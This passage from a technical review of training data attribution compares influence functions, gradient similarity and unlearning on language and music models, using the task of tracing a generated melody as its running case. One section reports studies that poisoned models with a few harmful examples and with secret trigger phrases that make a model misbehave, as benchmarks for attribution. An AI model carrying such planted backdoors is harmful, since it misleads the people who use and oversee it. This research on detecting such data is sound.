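| TRAK, coarse | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.022 | −7.58 | −1.93 |
| TRAK, fine | 0.641 | 0.772 | 0.002 | +0.73 | +0.55 |
| LoGra, semantic | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.000 | +1.41 | +1.71 |
| FactGraSS, semantic | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.000 | +2.47 | +2.68 |

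The first row shows why the check is useful. At the coarse stage, the gradient cosine produced by far the highest timbre score in the study, but it returned essentially the same group of tracks for every output. Those tracks happened to sound alike, so a reader who saw only the score could wrongly conclude that the method is excellent at tracing timbre. Without the leading component, the score fell to −7.57, which means the new top-ranked tracks were less alike than random ones.

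Collapse does not always produce a high z-score. TRAK collapsed almost as completely at the coarse stage, but its fixed group was unusually varied. TRAK was the best method in the piano test, so a good result on one model does not guarantee a good result on another, or even at another stage of the same model. Settings also matter, since adding a small damping constant to TRAK at the fine stage changed its harmony score from −5.70 to +1.25.

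Han and colleagues treat TRAK's fine-stage scores as not collapsed, although its κ of 0.641 is six times the value they read as a sign of collapse for TracIn. They have no fixed threshold for collapse. The first five components together hold 98% of the energy at this stage, so removing only the first leaves most of any shared structure in place.

They also checked whether TRAK's positive harmony score at this stage came from a single genre. It didn't, since the score was positive for outputs in all 13 genres, with averages between 1.06 and 1.45. But we would also expect this result if TRAK returned much the same tracks for every genre.

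The LoGra and FactGraSS scores at the semantic stage look much better. Their top-ranked tracks were more alike than random groups in timbre and rhythm, but less alike in harmony. Two of the three harmony features depend on key, so songs with the same chord progression in different keys can look unrelated. The harmony result is therefore only weak evidence that shared chords did not drive the rankings.

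### What audio embeddings measure

The same check works on similarity searches, which compare embeddings, the lists of numbers an encoder produces. Besides the song-matching encoder CLEWS, Han and colleagues tested CLAP, which was trained to match recordings with text descriptions, and MERT, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of music recordings. To see what each encoder mainly responds to, they measured how well musical features could predict the tracks' scores on the leading component.

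| Encoder | Timbre | Harmony | Rhythm | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.584 |
| CLEWS | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.280 |
| MERT | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.358 |

All three main directions follow timbre more than harmony or rhythm. MERT's 0.90 may be somewhat inflated because part of its training used the same kind of sound spectrum as one of the timbre features. CLAP had the highest κ, so its rankings depended least on the output.

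Other work also suggests that CLAP embeddings reflect the sound of the recording. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) recovered reverberation, loudness and spectral content from the embeddings. Two recordings of the same melody could therefore have very different embeddings because one was made in a church and the other in a small studio.

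CLEWS has the weakest link to every aspect in the table, yet it is much better than CLAP at finding reproductions. In a study by Kim and colleagues, listeners confirmed 32 generated parts as reproductions, of which CLEWS found 22 and CLAP found one. Nearly all of the parts that CLAP flagged shared no melody or chord progression with the recording it matched them to. A tune's identity depends on the order of its notes, which features averaged over a whole track do not capture.

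None of the 32 reproduced a composition in a different timbre, so they do not test the opening case, in which CLEWS would have to recognise the song's melody in a new arrangement. Kim and colleagues also counted only reproductions that at least one of their four search methods had flagged.

Vohra and Akama (2026), in *Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings*, found that CLAP's similarity scores match listeners' judgments of which music sounds similar roughly as well as the scores of models trained for that purpose. But two ballads with different tunes can sound alike, and a techno remix of a ballad can keep its tune but sound nothing like it.

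In tests with known source clips, Yu and Liu found a similar pattern across four encoders. On average, the top ten results contained 47% of the right clips when the target was an instrument, 24% when it was a melody and 10% when it was a genre.

One remedy is to score the aspects separately. *MERIT* (2026) adds three small networks to MERT that turn its embedding into separate similarity scores for melody, rhythm and timbre. An analyst could use these scores to see whether the song matches the eight bars in melody or only in drum sound.

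## Tests in which the right training examples are known

Researchers can also test influence functions on queries whose sources they already know, by checking whether those sources rank near the top. Yu and Liu did this for audio encoders. But a training sentence can state a fact without having taught it to the model, and a low rank may then be correct. Sindlinger and colleagues, who published the most careful of these tests in November 2026, therefore began by removing the presumed sources and retraining the model.

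### Removing a property from the corpus

Researchers split a training corpus into sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern, and sentences without it. They trained one language model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property, starting both from the same random parameters.

Each test query is a correct sentence paired with at least one wrong version, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than every wrong one. Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the queries that the full model passed and the second model failed, since the full model had probably learned the answers to these from the removed sentences. They then ranked training sentences by influence and measured the precision in the top ten, which is the share of those ten sentences that had the property.

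The ranking uses the difference between two scores:

contrast(z) = influence of z on the correct sentence − influence of z on the wrong sentence

The words "The boy hurt" occur in both versions, so their contribution largely cancels. The remainder comes mostly from the choice between "himself" and "herself".

The models were small, with at most 356 million parameters, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the gradient cosine, TrackStar and K-FAC on a pool of 5 million training sentences. They also ran BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25 doesn't use the model, so its results show how well simple word matching performs.

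### Grammatical patterns

The table gives the results for the largest model. Accuracy is the share of all test pairs that a model passed, and the last three columns give the precision in the top ten.

| Pattern | Correct and wrong version | Accuracy with and without the pattern in training | Queries kept | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% / 91% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
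| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% / 54% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% / 45% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% / 50% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns, and most of its top-ranked sentences that counted as incorrect still had some grammatical connection to the query. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The precision figures therefore somewhat understate how relevant the results were.

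BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, roughly matched K-FAC on "which" questions and did worse on the other two patterns. The reflexive test favors BM25 because, once the shared words cancel, BM25 is searching for "himself", and Sindlinger and colleagues identified the reflexive sentences by looking for such words.

#### How much the number of right answers matters

Common patterns are easier to match by chance, so precision on each pattern should be compared with that pattern's frequency in the pool. Sindlinger and colleagues do not report those frequencies, but they describe sentences with "there" as frequent and the "which" questions as very rare in written text.

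Suppose 1 sentence in 200 had a quantifier after "there". The pool would then contain 25,000 right answers, and ten random sentences would include one only about 5% of the time, so K-FAC's 86% is far too high to be luck. But a method can get such a result while missing nearly all the right answers. If it gave a very high score to only 1 in 1,000 of them, those 25 sentences would still be more than enough to fill the top ten. If the pool contained only one right answer, the same method would find it for one query in 1,000. High precision on grammar is therefore poor evidence that a method could find the one song that contains a melody.

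Frequency does not explain the order of the results, though. K-FAC reached 50% on the rare "which" questions but only 30% on reflexive pronouns, which are surely much more common. Labeling errors may be part of the reason. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences that the filter marked as the right kind of "which" question were correctly marked, and the filter missed 38% of the true ones.

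Much of the success also came from shared words. Of the reflexive sentences K-FAC ranked in its top ten, 96% contained the same pronoun as the query. For reflexives and "which" questions, precision was only slightly higher on queries the model had learned from the removed sentences than on queries it had not learned. So the scores may partly have reflected wording shared by the query and the training sentence, whether or not the model relied on it.

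#### The need for a wrong version

In ordinary attribution, there is an output but no wrong version to compare it with. Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version alone. This worked nearly as well as using both versions for quantifiers and "which" questions, but much worse for reflexives and words that need a negative.

In the opening case, an analyst could perhaps create the missing version by writing eight bars with the same chords, tempo and instruments but a different melody. Ranking songs by the difference between their attribution scores for the two versions should then largely cancel the influence of the chords. This method still needs testing on music, and its results would depend on the replacement melody.

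### Facts

A fact is closer to distinctive content than a grammatical pattern is, because fewer sentences support it. Sindlinger and colleagues repeated their experiment with facts that link two names, such as Paris and France. The model had to rank the right answer first in three different phrasings. The filter removed every sentence that contained both names in a fact. For names with fewer than 30,000 mentions, it also removed sentences with only one of the two.

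Removing these sentences had little effect. A model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right, and the filtered model got 17.3%. The full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, and the reverse was true for 158 facts. Some of the 158 are probably side effects of the filter, since deleting "Warsaw" makes a model less likely to wrongly name Warsaw as another country's capital. But if accidental changes were about as common in both directions, more than half of the 261 facts kept for the test might not have depended on the removed sentences.

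The best precision in the top ten was 26% for the Wikipedia model and 35% for a model trained on the other corpus. These figures are well above chance. The filter removed about 2.3 million Wikipedia sentences for some 660 facts, or roughly 3,600 per fact if few sentences applied to more than one fact. Even if all 3,600 counted as correct, a random sentence from the pool would be correct less than 0.1% of the time.

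For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten contained just one of the two names, and only 19% contained both. About 22% had no finite verb, and most of these were fragments such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments' high ranking on the division by gradient length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

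Some of the single-name sentences may actually have influenced the answer. A model trained on many sentences containing "France" is more likely to answer "France", whatever the question. The ranking would then correctly describe how the model arrived at its answer but be useless to someone looking for the source of the information.

#### Stating a fact and moving the model

Chang and colleagues measured these two things separately in their 8-billion-parameter model. They used 5,415 facts and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. On average, 2.5 sentences were known to state each fact. They scored each query as 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, then averaged the scores. This average, called the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct sentence is always second.

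To measure influence, they took the finished model, trained it for one more step on one retrieved sentence and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They averaged the change over the top ten sentences. They then repeated both tests on the web passages in the model's own training corpus, using another model to judge whether a passage stated the fact.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Change in probability, Wikipedia | Mean reciprocal rank, web | Change in probability, web |
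|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | not tested | not tested |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but the text TrackStar found changed the model's answer more. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, less than the text TrackStar found did.

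This influence test suits TrackStar because the effect of one training step depends mainly on how well two gradients align, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures how a passage would change the model after training, when a sentence that taught it a fact may have no further effect. Sentences stating a fact may therefore have been important when the model learned it, even if they have little influence now. The results still show that a high influence score is weak evidence that a passage contains the information in the output.

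In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model guesses from the statistical link between names and nationalities. Someone who saw only the correct answer and a high-ranking passage with the same first name could easily think they had found the source.

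TrackStar did best on facts of moderate frequency. When 100 to 1,000 passages mentioned both names, close to 40% of its top ten passages stated the fact. For rarer facts, more of the retrieved passages matched only part of a name. The share also fell for facts with more than 10,000 mentions, partly because some of those test items were faulty and probably also because the gradients of well-learned facts almost vanish, as in the one-weight model. For "Munich Symphony Orchestra" and "Germany", the top-ranked passage was a listing for a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam.

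As Chang and colleagues' models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar got better at finding passages that state the fact, so the gap between it and text search may be smaller for today's much larger models.

#### What happens in a larger pool

TRAK's score depended heavily on the number of distractors. When Chang and colleagues set each fact's true sentences against only 300 distractors, as earlier tests had done, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. Random guessing would give about 0.02 with one right sentence among 301. Against all 19.6 million sentences, TRAK scored 0.001. Chang and colleagues attribute most of this failure to the type of gradient TRAK uses and its lack of normalisation.

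Even a sound method would do worse in a larger pool. A method that scores the right sentence above 99.9% of wrong ones would usually rank it first among 300 distractors, but among 19.6 million, about 19,600 wrong sentences would rank above it. The piano benchmark in which TRAK beat the other methods had only 5,000 training segments, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would perform on a commercial catalogue with millions of recordings.

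#### Removing the advantage of shared words

BM25 may do well on facts because the test sentences repeat the words of the query. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for attribution in language models, changes names in the training texts to prevent this. For example, it might replace Microsoft with Google throughout the evidence for a fact, so that the model learns a consistent but false version of it.

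| Share of supporting texts found in the top 50 | Model with 1 billion parameters (Pythia) | Model with 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31% | 31% |
| Representation similarity | 38% | 63% |
| Gradient cosine | 49% | 63% |
| Gradient dot product | 47% | 23% |

Representation similarity compares the numbers that the language model's last layer computes for two texts, which takes far less computation than gradients. BM25's lead disappeared, which supports the suspicion about shared words. In the larger model, however, the gradient cosine did no better than representation similarity, so the result does not clearly favor influence methods.

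A tune in a new key or arrangement is like a fact with changed names, in that the surface changes but the content stays the same. Methods that use the music model itself may therefore help where a search for matching audio fails, although this test involved only text.

Influence functions can also be more sensitive to wording than a text search. Grosse and colleagues made up a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and calculated how much invented training sentences would influence a model's completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Reworded sentences kept their high scores as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the score fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made almost no further difference. The drop may correctly reflect how language models learn, but it means an influence ranking can miss a document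 that plainly contains the fact.

### Rare sources among similar material

A song in a large catalogue is a rare source surrounded by similar ones. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens as the examples being sought get rarer. They further trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on small data sets in which 20 examples gave harmful answers and the rest were harmless.

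The 20 examples clearly mattered as a group. Llama 2, one of the two models, gave harmful answers to 0.24% of test requests before this training and to about 90% after it. After training on harmless examples alone, the rate was 0.48%. For each harmful answer, Li and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20. The table gives the results for Llama 2. LiSSA is the older step-by-step approximation to the curvature calculation, and DataInf is a faster one.

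| Harmful share of the training data | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 25% | 29% | 41% | 53% | 98% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7% | 98% |

Random guessing would be right as often as the share in the first column, so at a share of 8% none of the influence methods beat guessing, and two were far worse. When the model gave instructions for insider trading, DataInf gave the top rank to an answer about recycling paper. In the other model, Mistral, the influence methods were right 10% to 21% of the time at the same share.

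A second test used secret phrases that make a model misbehave, and measured how often the influence methods found training examples with the same phrase as the query. For Llama 2, they were right 72% or 73% of the time when there was one phrase, but between 26% and 43% of the time when there were five and each query had to be matched to the right one. On one set of arithmetic problems, the influence methods found an example of the same type at least 94% of the time in both models.

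These results are discouraging for tracing a single song, but they may be partly specific to the versions that Li and colleagues tested, which keep gradient length in the score. A similar test by Jiao and colleagues shows that an influence method can work even when the relevant examples are rare. They used fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored the rankings by roughly the average precision as one works down the list, on which a random order would get about 0.01. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the gradient cosine, which ignores gradient length, scored 0.69, and the dot product, which keeps it, scored 0.55.

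Look-alike examples were a bigger problem. Jiao and colleagues added about 70 to 120 examples in which the answer politely refuses a harmful request. The requests are the same kind as in the unsafe examples, but the answers are the opposite.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity, 8 billion parameters | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient cosine, 8 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.44 |
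| Gradient cosine, 1 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC, 1 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect harmful text | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The harmless examples in Li and colleagues' test were ordinary requests about things like recycling, which look nothing like instructions for a crime. Representation similarity would probably have done much worse if the data had included refusals.

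For the eight bars, the look-alikes are all the other slow ballads with the same chords. WildGuard's performance hardly dropped because it examines the content that separates the two groups. The musical equivalent would be a program or a person comparing the melodies directly. Jiao and colleagues found no method that was best on every task, so their results are not a sound basis for choosing one for music.

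#### Generic features of a query

Look-alikes rank so high partly because the loss covers everything in a query, including its format and general topic. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) warn that attribution from single examples can favour similar syntax over similar meaning. As Sindlinger and colleagues summarise their results, influence on the loss picked out training examples tied to generic concepts in the query rather than to the trait under study.

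Kowal and colleagues replace the query's loss with a direction inside the model that represents a concept. One way to find such a direction is to train a simple classifier on the model's activations. In their tests, this method and faster approximations to it performed about as well as ordinary influence functions, and the approximations were more than ten times as fast.

The remedy suits shared patterns better than single sources. Many examples can define a direction for harmful advice, or perhaps for the twelve-bar blues, but one recording provides very little data for defining a direction for its melody. Shared concepts may also not come from any small set of sources. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports that a network still learned a concept after the examples that had contributed most to it were removed.

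### Word-for-word passages

The clearest success came early, in 2023, when Grosse and colleagues tested whether their influence functions could detect memorisation at all. They took six famous passages that a model could complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address and the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, and searched millions of training sequences for the most influential ones. The top results always contained the exact passage. For queries of this kind, the top 100 sequences all contained nearly identical text in every model they examined.

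This shows that a word-for-word match can stand out in a very large pool, which is encouraging for copying disputes. However, famous passages are distinctive only in that each has a work count of 1. The corpus contained at least 100 copies of each, so the search had many chances to succeed. The test does not show whether the method would find a passage that occurs in a single file.

The top-ranked file may not be the origin either. For the line from *Anna Karenina*, it was a review that quoted Tolstoy's sentence while discussing a different novel, *The Dinner*. Paying the owner of that file would have rewarded the reviewer.

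No single cut-off score could separate copying from general influence across these queries. In the largest model, one more copy of the Gettysburg text would raise the probability of its completion by an estimated 57%, compared with only 0.9% for Tolstoy's line. The Gettysburg completion is much longer, which gives its probability more room to rise. For another query, an article that only shared the output's theme scored 14 times as high as the copy of Tolstoy's line.

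Only parts of the melody in the opening case match note for note, so it falls between a word-for-word passage and a reworded fact. On this evidence, an analyst should first run a direct melody search, then use influence scores to judge whether the model drew on the recordings it finds.

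## What limits attribution at full scale

Commercial models train on far more data than most of these tests used. Attribution therefore takes more computation, and the added data worsens several mathematical problems. Most of these problems make it harder to find the one source of a melody than to notice that thousands of songs share its chords.

### Storage and computation

To rank a whole corpus, a gradient-based tool needs a gradient for every training example. *LoRIF*, published in January 2026, gives figures for GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and 232,585 training sequences of 512 tokens each. At four bytes per entry, one full gradient takes about 0.5 gigabytes, and all of them take about 115 terabytes. LoGra, with 64-fold compression, needs 2.53 MiB (about 2.7 million bytes) per sequence:

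2.53 MiB × 232,585 ≈ 575 GiB

The text itself would fit in about half a gigabyte. A million three-minute songs, cut into ten-second segments, would give 18 million examples, which would need about 43 TiB at the same size per example. A large company can afford that much storage.

Computing the gradients is a bigger obstacle. Large models usually go through their training data only once or a few times, so one gradient pass over the corpus can take nearly as much compute as training did. A tool that doesn't store the gradients has to repeat the pass for each new batch of queries. For GPT-2 small, EK-FAC took 20 hours this way, while LoGra took three and a half minutes with stored gradients.

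#### What a sample leaves out

Scoring only a random 1% of the corpus saves money, but if the song in the opening case is the only source of the melody, the sample will miss it 99% of the time. If 5,000 songs contain the chords, the sample will include about 50 of them, and the chance of missing them all is practically zero.

If the sample omits the real source, another ballad will still rank first and may look like the source. Finding no match in the sample is weak evidence that an element is rare, because an element found in 300 songs has about a 5% chance of being absent from a 1% sample. The sample should be drawn from works rather than files, because 5,000 copies of one recording would put about 50 files in the sample, as many as an element found in 5,000 different songs.

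Another way is to filter the corpus by similarity. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selects the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query and computes influence only for those. This can keep a rare source, and it removes many of the distractors that ruined TRAK's results in a large pool. But the source is lost if the filter doesn't rate it as similar to the query. A melody search would probably keep the song, while a search based on overall sound could lose it.

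Filtered candidates can't show how common the material is, because the filter selects works that resemble the query. An analyst therefore needs a filter to look for the source and a separate random sample to estimate how many works share the material.

### Gradient compression

Stronger compression saves storage but makes the scores less accurate. The table gives results for GPT-2 small, with accuracy measured by the LDS.

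| Method | Storage | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | 2 GiB | 0.39 |
| LoGra, 64-fold compression | 575 GiB | 0.31 |
| LoGra, 256-fold compression | 144 GiB | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, higher-quality setting | 511 GiB | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, smallest setting with similar accuracy to 256-fold LoGra | 17 GiB | 0.21 |
| Gradient dot product, 64-fold compression | 575 GiB | 0.06 |

LoRIF saves space by storing a layer's compressed gradient as a product of short lists. A 192 × 192 gradient has 36,864 entries, but two lists of 192 numbers can represent its strongest pattern. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix, which avoids storing and inverting the whole matrix.

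The largest test used a language model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples. LoRIF needed 334 GiB and processed a batch of queries in under four minutes, while LoGra needed 1,815 GiB and 18 minutes. One training step on the examples LoRIF retrieved raised the probability of the model's answers by 0.26%, compared with 0.18% for LoGra's examples. However, the training examples came from a later round of fine-tuning rather than the much larger pretraining corpus, and nobody retrained the model to check the scores.

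Compression does the most harm when the search is for a rare source. If the strongest pattern in a segment's gradient comes from the drums, the melody may be lost from the compressed gradient. Chords can be lost from one song's gradient too, but thousands of other songs contain the same chords. Losing a single source would barely change the LDS.

Shortening the examples causes a similar problem. In the 70-billion-parameter test, each example was cut to at most 512 tokens, so a distinctive passage later in a document could not have been found. A stock phrase, however, would probably occur early in some other document.

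### Singular curvature

The influence function needs damping when the curvature matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse. Damping adds a constant, often a tenth of the average curvature.

In the two-parameter example, the curvature was 100 for the chords and 1 for the unusual leap, so this rule adds about 5 to each. The chords' weight barely changes, from 1/100 to 1/105, but the leap's weight falls from 1 to about 1/6. Damping therefore mainly lowers the scores of rare material.

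Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the matrix. Starting from the finished model, they continue training with added random noise and a pull back towards the original parameters. They record the losses on the training examples and queries at many points along the way. The influence of example z on query q is then

BIF(z, q) = −Cov(L(z), L(q))

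where the covariance measures how far the two losses rise and fall together. The formula comes from giving each set of parameters a probability proportional to exp(−total loss). Increasing the weight of z by a small amount changes the average loss on q at a rate equal to minus the covariance. If the losses on the song and on the eight bars tend to rise together, more weight on the song makes the eight bars more probable.

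This solves the inversion problem, but rare material still loses weight because the pull towards the original parameters acts like damping. In the one-weight model, the method gives a sole source a score of half its true effect, the same as the influence function does.

Kreer and colleagues compared their method with EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, using a network with about 2 million parameters. The two had similar LDS values, but EK-FAC was about five times as fast. On a language model with 14 million parameters, their method was less accurate. On the largest language models they tried, it was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC, but they used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries and did not retrain the models to check accuracy.

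In their ICLR 2026 slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the limits as about 3 billion parameters, 50 million tokens and uncertainty over how to choose the settings. The amount of computation is a further obstacle for a large catalogue. Scoring 18 million music segments on each of the 2,000 noisy versions of the model used in the speed test would require 36 billion loss calculations. In practice, an analyst would have to filter or sample the segments first, which could remove the source.

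### Unfinished convergence

The influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum. If it stops earlier, the parameters have had time to respond fully to common material but not to rare material. Suppose an example's gradient stays the same during training. After T steps of size η, the parameters have made only this fraction of the movement that the undamped formula assumes:

1 − (1 − ηh)^T

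where h is the curvature. With η = 0.001 and 100 steps, the fraction is almost 100% for the chords and about 10% for the leap. The undamped formula would therefore exaggerate the leap's effect about tenfold. With damping of 5, it would exaggerate the effect by less than a factor of two.

Too much damping hides rare sources, while too little can push unusual but unimportant songs to the top of the ranking. The best amount depends on how long the model trained. Scores for shared patterns are much less sensitive to the amount of damping.

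*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows when the assumption is reasonable. It compares influence functions with unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step. Under certain conditions, the two methods' estimates converge as training continues with ever smaller steps, even if the loss has many minima. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The methods may agree much less for a commercial model trained on most songs only once.

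### Noise between training runs

Training twice on the same data gives different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that this randomness changes even the influence measured by retraining. Attribution methods also add noise, for example through random compression. Vary and colleagues explain that averaging scores over repeated runs of a method reduces the noise from the method, but not the differences between retrained models.

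Suppose the loss on the eight bars has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. If removing the song raises the average loss by 0.1, a few runs with and without it should be enough to detect the effect. If removing one of the many songs with the same chords raises it by only 0.001, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 20,000 runs of each kind. Noise therefore hides weak sources and individual examples of a shared pattern, but a strong sole source can still be detected.

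Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken. Removing many examples at once gives a clearer signal, which is why Han and colleagues removed 3,000 segments at a time.

An example's average effect can also differ from its effect in a particular model. If only one training run in ten memorises the song, the song's average effect is about a tenth of its effect in that run. Distributional attribution compares the full range of outcomes with and without an example, so it could reveal the minority of runs in which the song mattered. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training images of handwritten digits whose removal changed how much the results varied between runs but had little effect on the average. Their network was very small, and the result still doesn't show which outcome occurred in a company's finished model.

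*MAGIC* (2025) addresses that problem by holding the randomness fixed and predicting how the same training run would have ended with different data. But this would require the developer's exact training setup, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

### Interactions among examples

Adding up separate scores can badly underestimate the effect of a shared pattern, as in the one-weight model, or of a source with many near-duplicates. The error is smaller for a unique source, unless the output also depends on something else, such as a second song that supplies the rhythm.

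Measuring every interaction is infeasible at this scale because 18 million segments form about 160 trillion pairs, even without counting larger groups. Bayesian influence functions capture more complicated interactions among a model's parameters, but they don't solve this problem because they still score each training example separately.

### Several training stages

Many developers pretrain a model on a huge corpus and then fine-tune it on a smaller one. An analyst who scores only the fine-tuning data cannot find a song that appeared only in pretraining, though the four chords will probably occur in both sets.

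Bao and colleagues trace a fine-tuned model's output back to the pretraining data with

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ (H_fine + αI)⁻¹ H_pre⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last two terms estimate how far the pretraining example moved the original model. The term before them estimates, up to a constant factor, how much of that movement survived fine-tuning. Here α is the strength of an assumed pull towards the pretrained parameters. A tenth of the movement survives in directions where the fine-tuning curvature is nine times α, and nearly all of it survives where the curvature is close to zero. A melody learned in pretraining could therefore persist if the fine-tuning data contains nothing like it.

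The formula did better than the single-stage version on a fact-tracing test, and Bao and colleagues also tried it on a 3-billion-parameter language model. The formula relies on the fine-tuned parameters staying close to the pretrained ones, which is less plausible the longer fine-tuning runs.

Attribution is harder when a model's own outputs become training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing an early example can then also change the later data. If a model learns a song and developers train further on the imitations it produces, removing only the song from the final data leaves those imitations in place. Both rare and shared material can spread this way, but the origin of a rare melody is easier to lose.

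*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested attribution in reinforcement learning, where a model generates attempts and learns from rewards for them. Three runs with identical settings showed the same trained behaviour at strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. In one comparison, ranking the attempts by the probability the model assigned to their words scored 0.72, while two gradient methods scored 0.67 and 0.65 (chance is 0.5). A high gradient score may therefore partly reflect how fluent an attempt is.

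### Attribution by unlearning

In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025), Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony tried to avoid computing a separate gradient for every song. They trained a text-to-music diffusion model, which turns random noise into music over many small steps, on 115,000 tracks, or about 4,356 hours.

One could make the model unlearn each track and check whether it became worse at producing the output, but that would require 115,000 rounds of unlearning. Choi and colleagues reverse the test. They make the model unlearn the output once, then measure how much its loss on each training track rises:

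score = loss on the track after unlearning − loss before

To unlearn the output q, they change the parameters in the direction that raises its loss, while limiting the damage to everything else:

θ = θ₀ + (1/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(q)

Here θ₀ is the original set of parameters, N is the number of training tracks, and F is a diagonal approximation of the curvature matrix. For one small step, the score is approximately an influence function computed with F, so the method has many of the same problems. A diagonal matrix also can't properly discount a common pattern that depends on a combination of parameters.

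#### What the music study tested

Choi and colleagues first made the model unlearn 40 varied training tracks, one at a time, and checked whether the unlearned track had the largest rise in loss. With the best settings, it always ranked first among the 115,000 tracks.

Under another setting, the average rank was about 6,616. The training software had filled the end of short tracks with silence, so unlearning a short track also meant unlearning the silence it shared with many others. Here, common material clearly hid the source. Excluding the silence from the unlearning step fixed the problem, but silence is much easier to recognise and remove than a chord progression.

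The test shows that the method can recognise an exact copy of a training track. The eight bars are only a partial match, so they would be harder to recognise.

The second test used 16 newly generated tracks. The unlearning scores were concentrated on a few training tracks and had correlations of 0.46 with CLAP similarity and 0.32 with CLEWS. But nobody knew the true sources, and there was no retraining test, so the concentration could mean that the method found important sources or that a few tracks scored high for other reasons.

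Each output took about 20 minutes of unlearning on one high-end GPU, followed by five hours on eight GPUs to calculate the losses. That is roughly 40 GPU-hours, so 1,000 outputs would need about 40,000.

#### The 2026 refinement

In May 2026, another Sony team published a better unlearning method and tested it by retraining, although only on images. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, made three main changes:

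- The model continues to train on the original data while it unlearns the output, and stops when its loss on the output is close to that of an untrained model.
- The score measures the relative change in loss. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. This could help with memorised songs, whose losses start very low.
- The same random noise is used before and after unlearning, so chance differences in noise don't look like influence.

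For each of 20 generated images, Serrà and colleagues selected the 2% of training images with the highest scores. They removed all these images together, retrained the model and generated the 20 images again from the same random starting points. They repeated this six times and compared the changes with those caused by removing random images. In the table, 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench10 (art) | COCO (captioned photographs) |
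|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unlearning method that the music study adapted | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAS, an influence-function method | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
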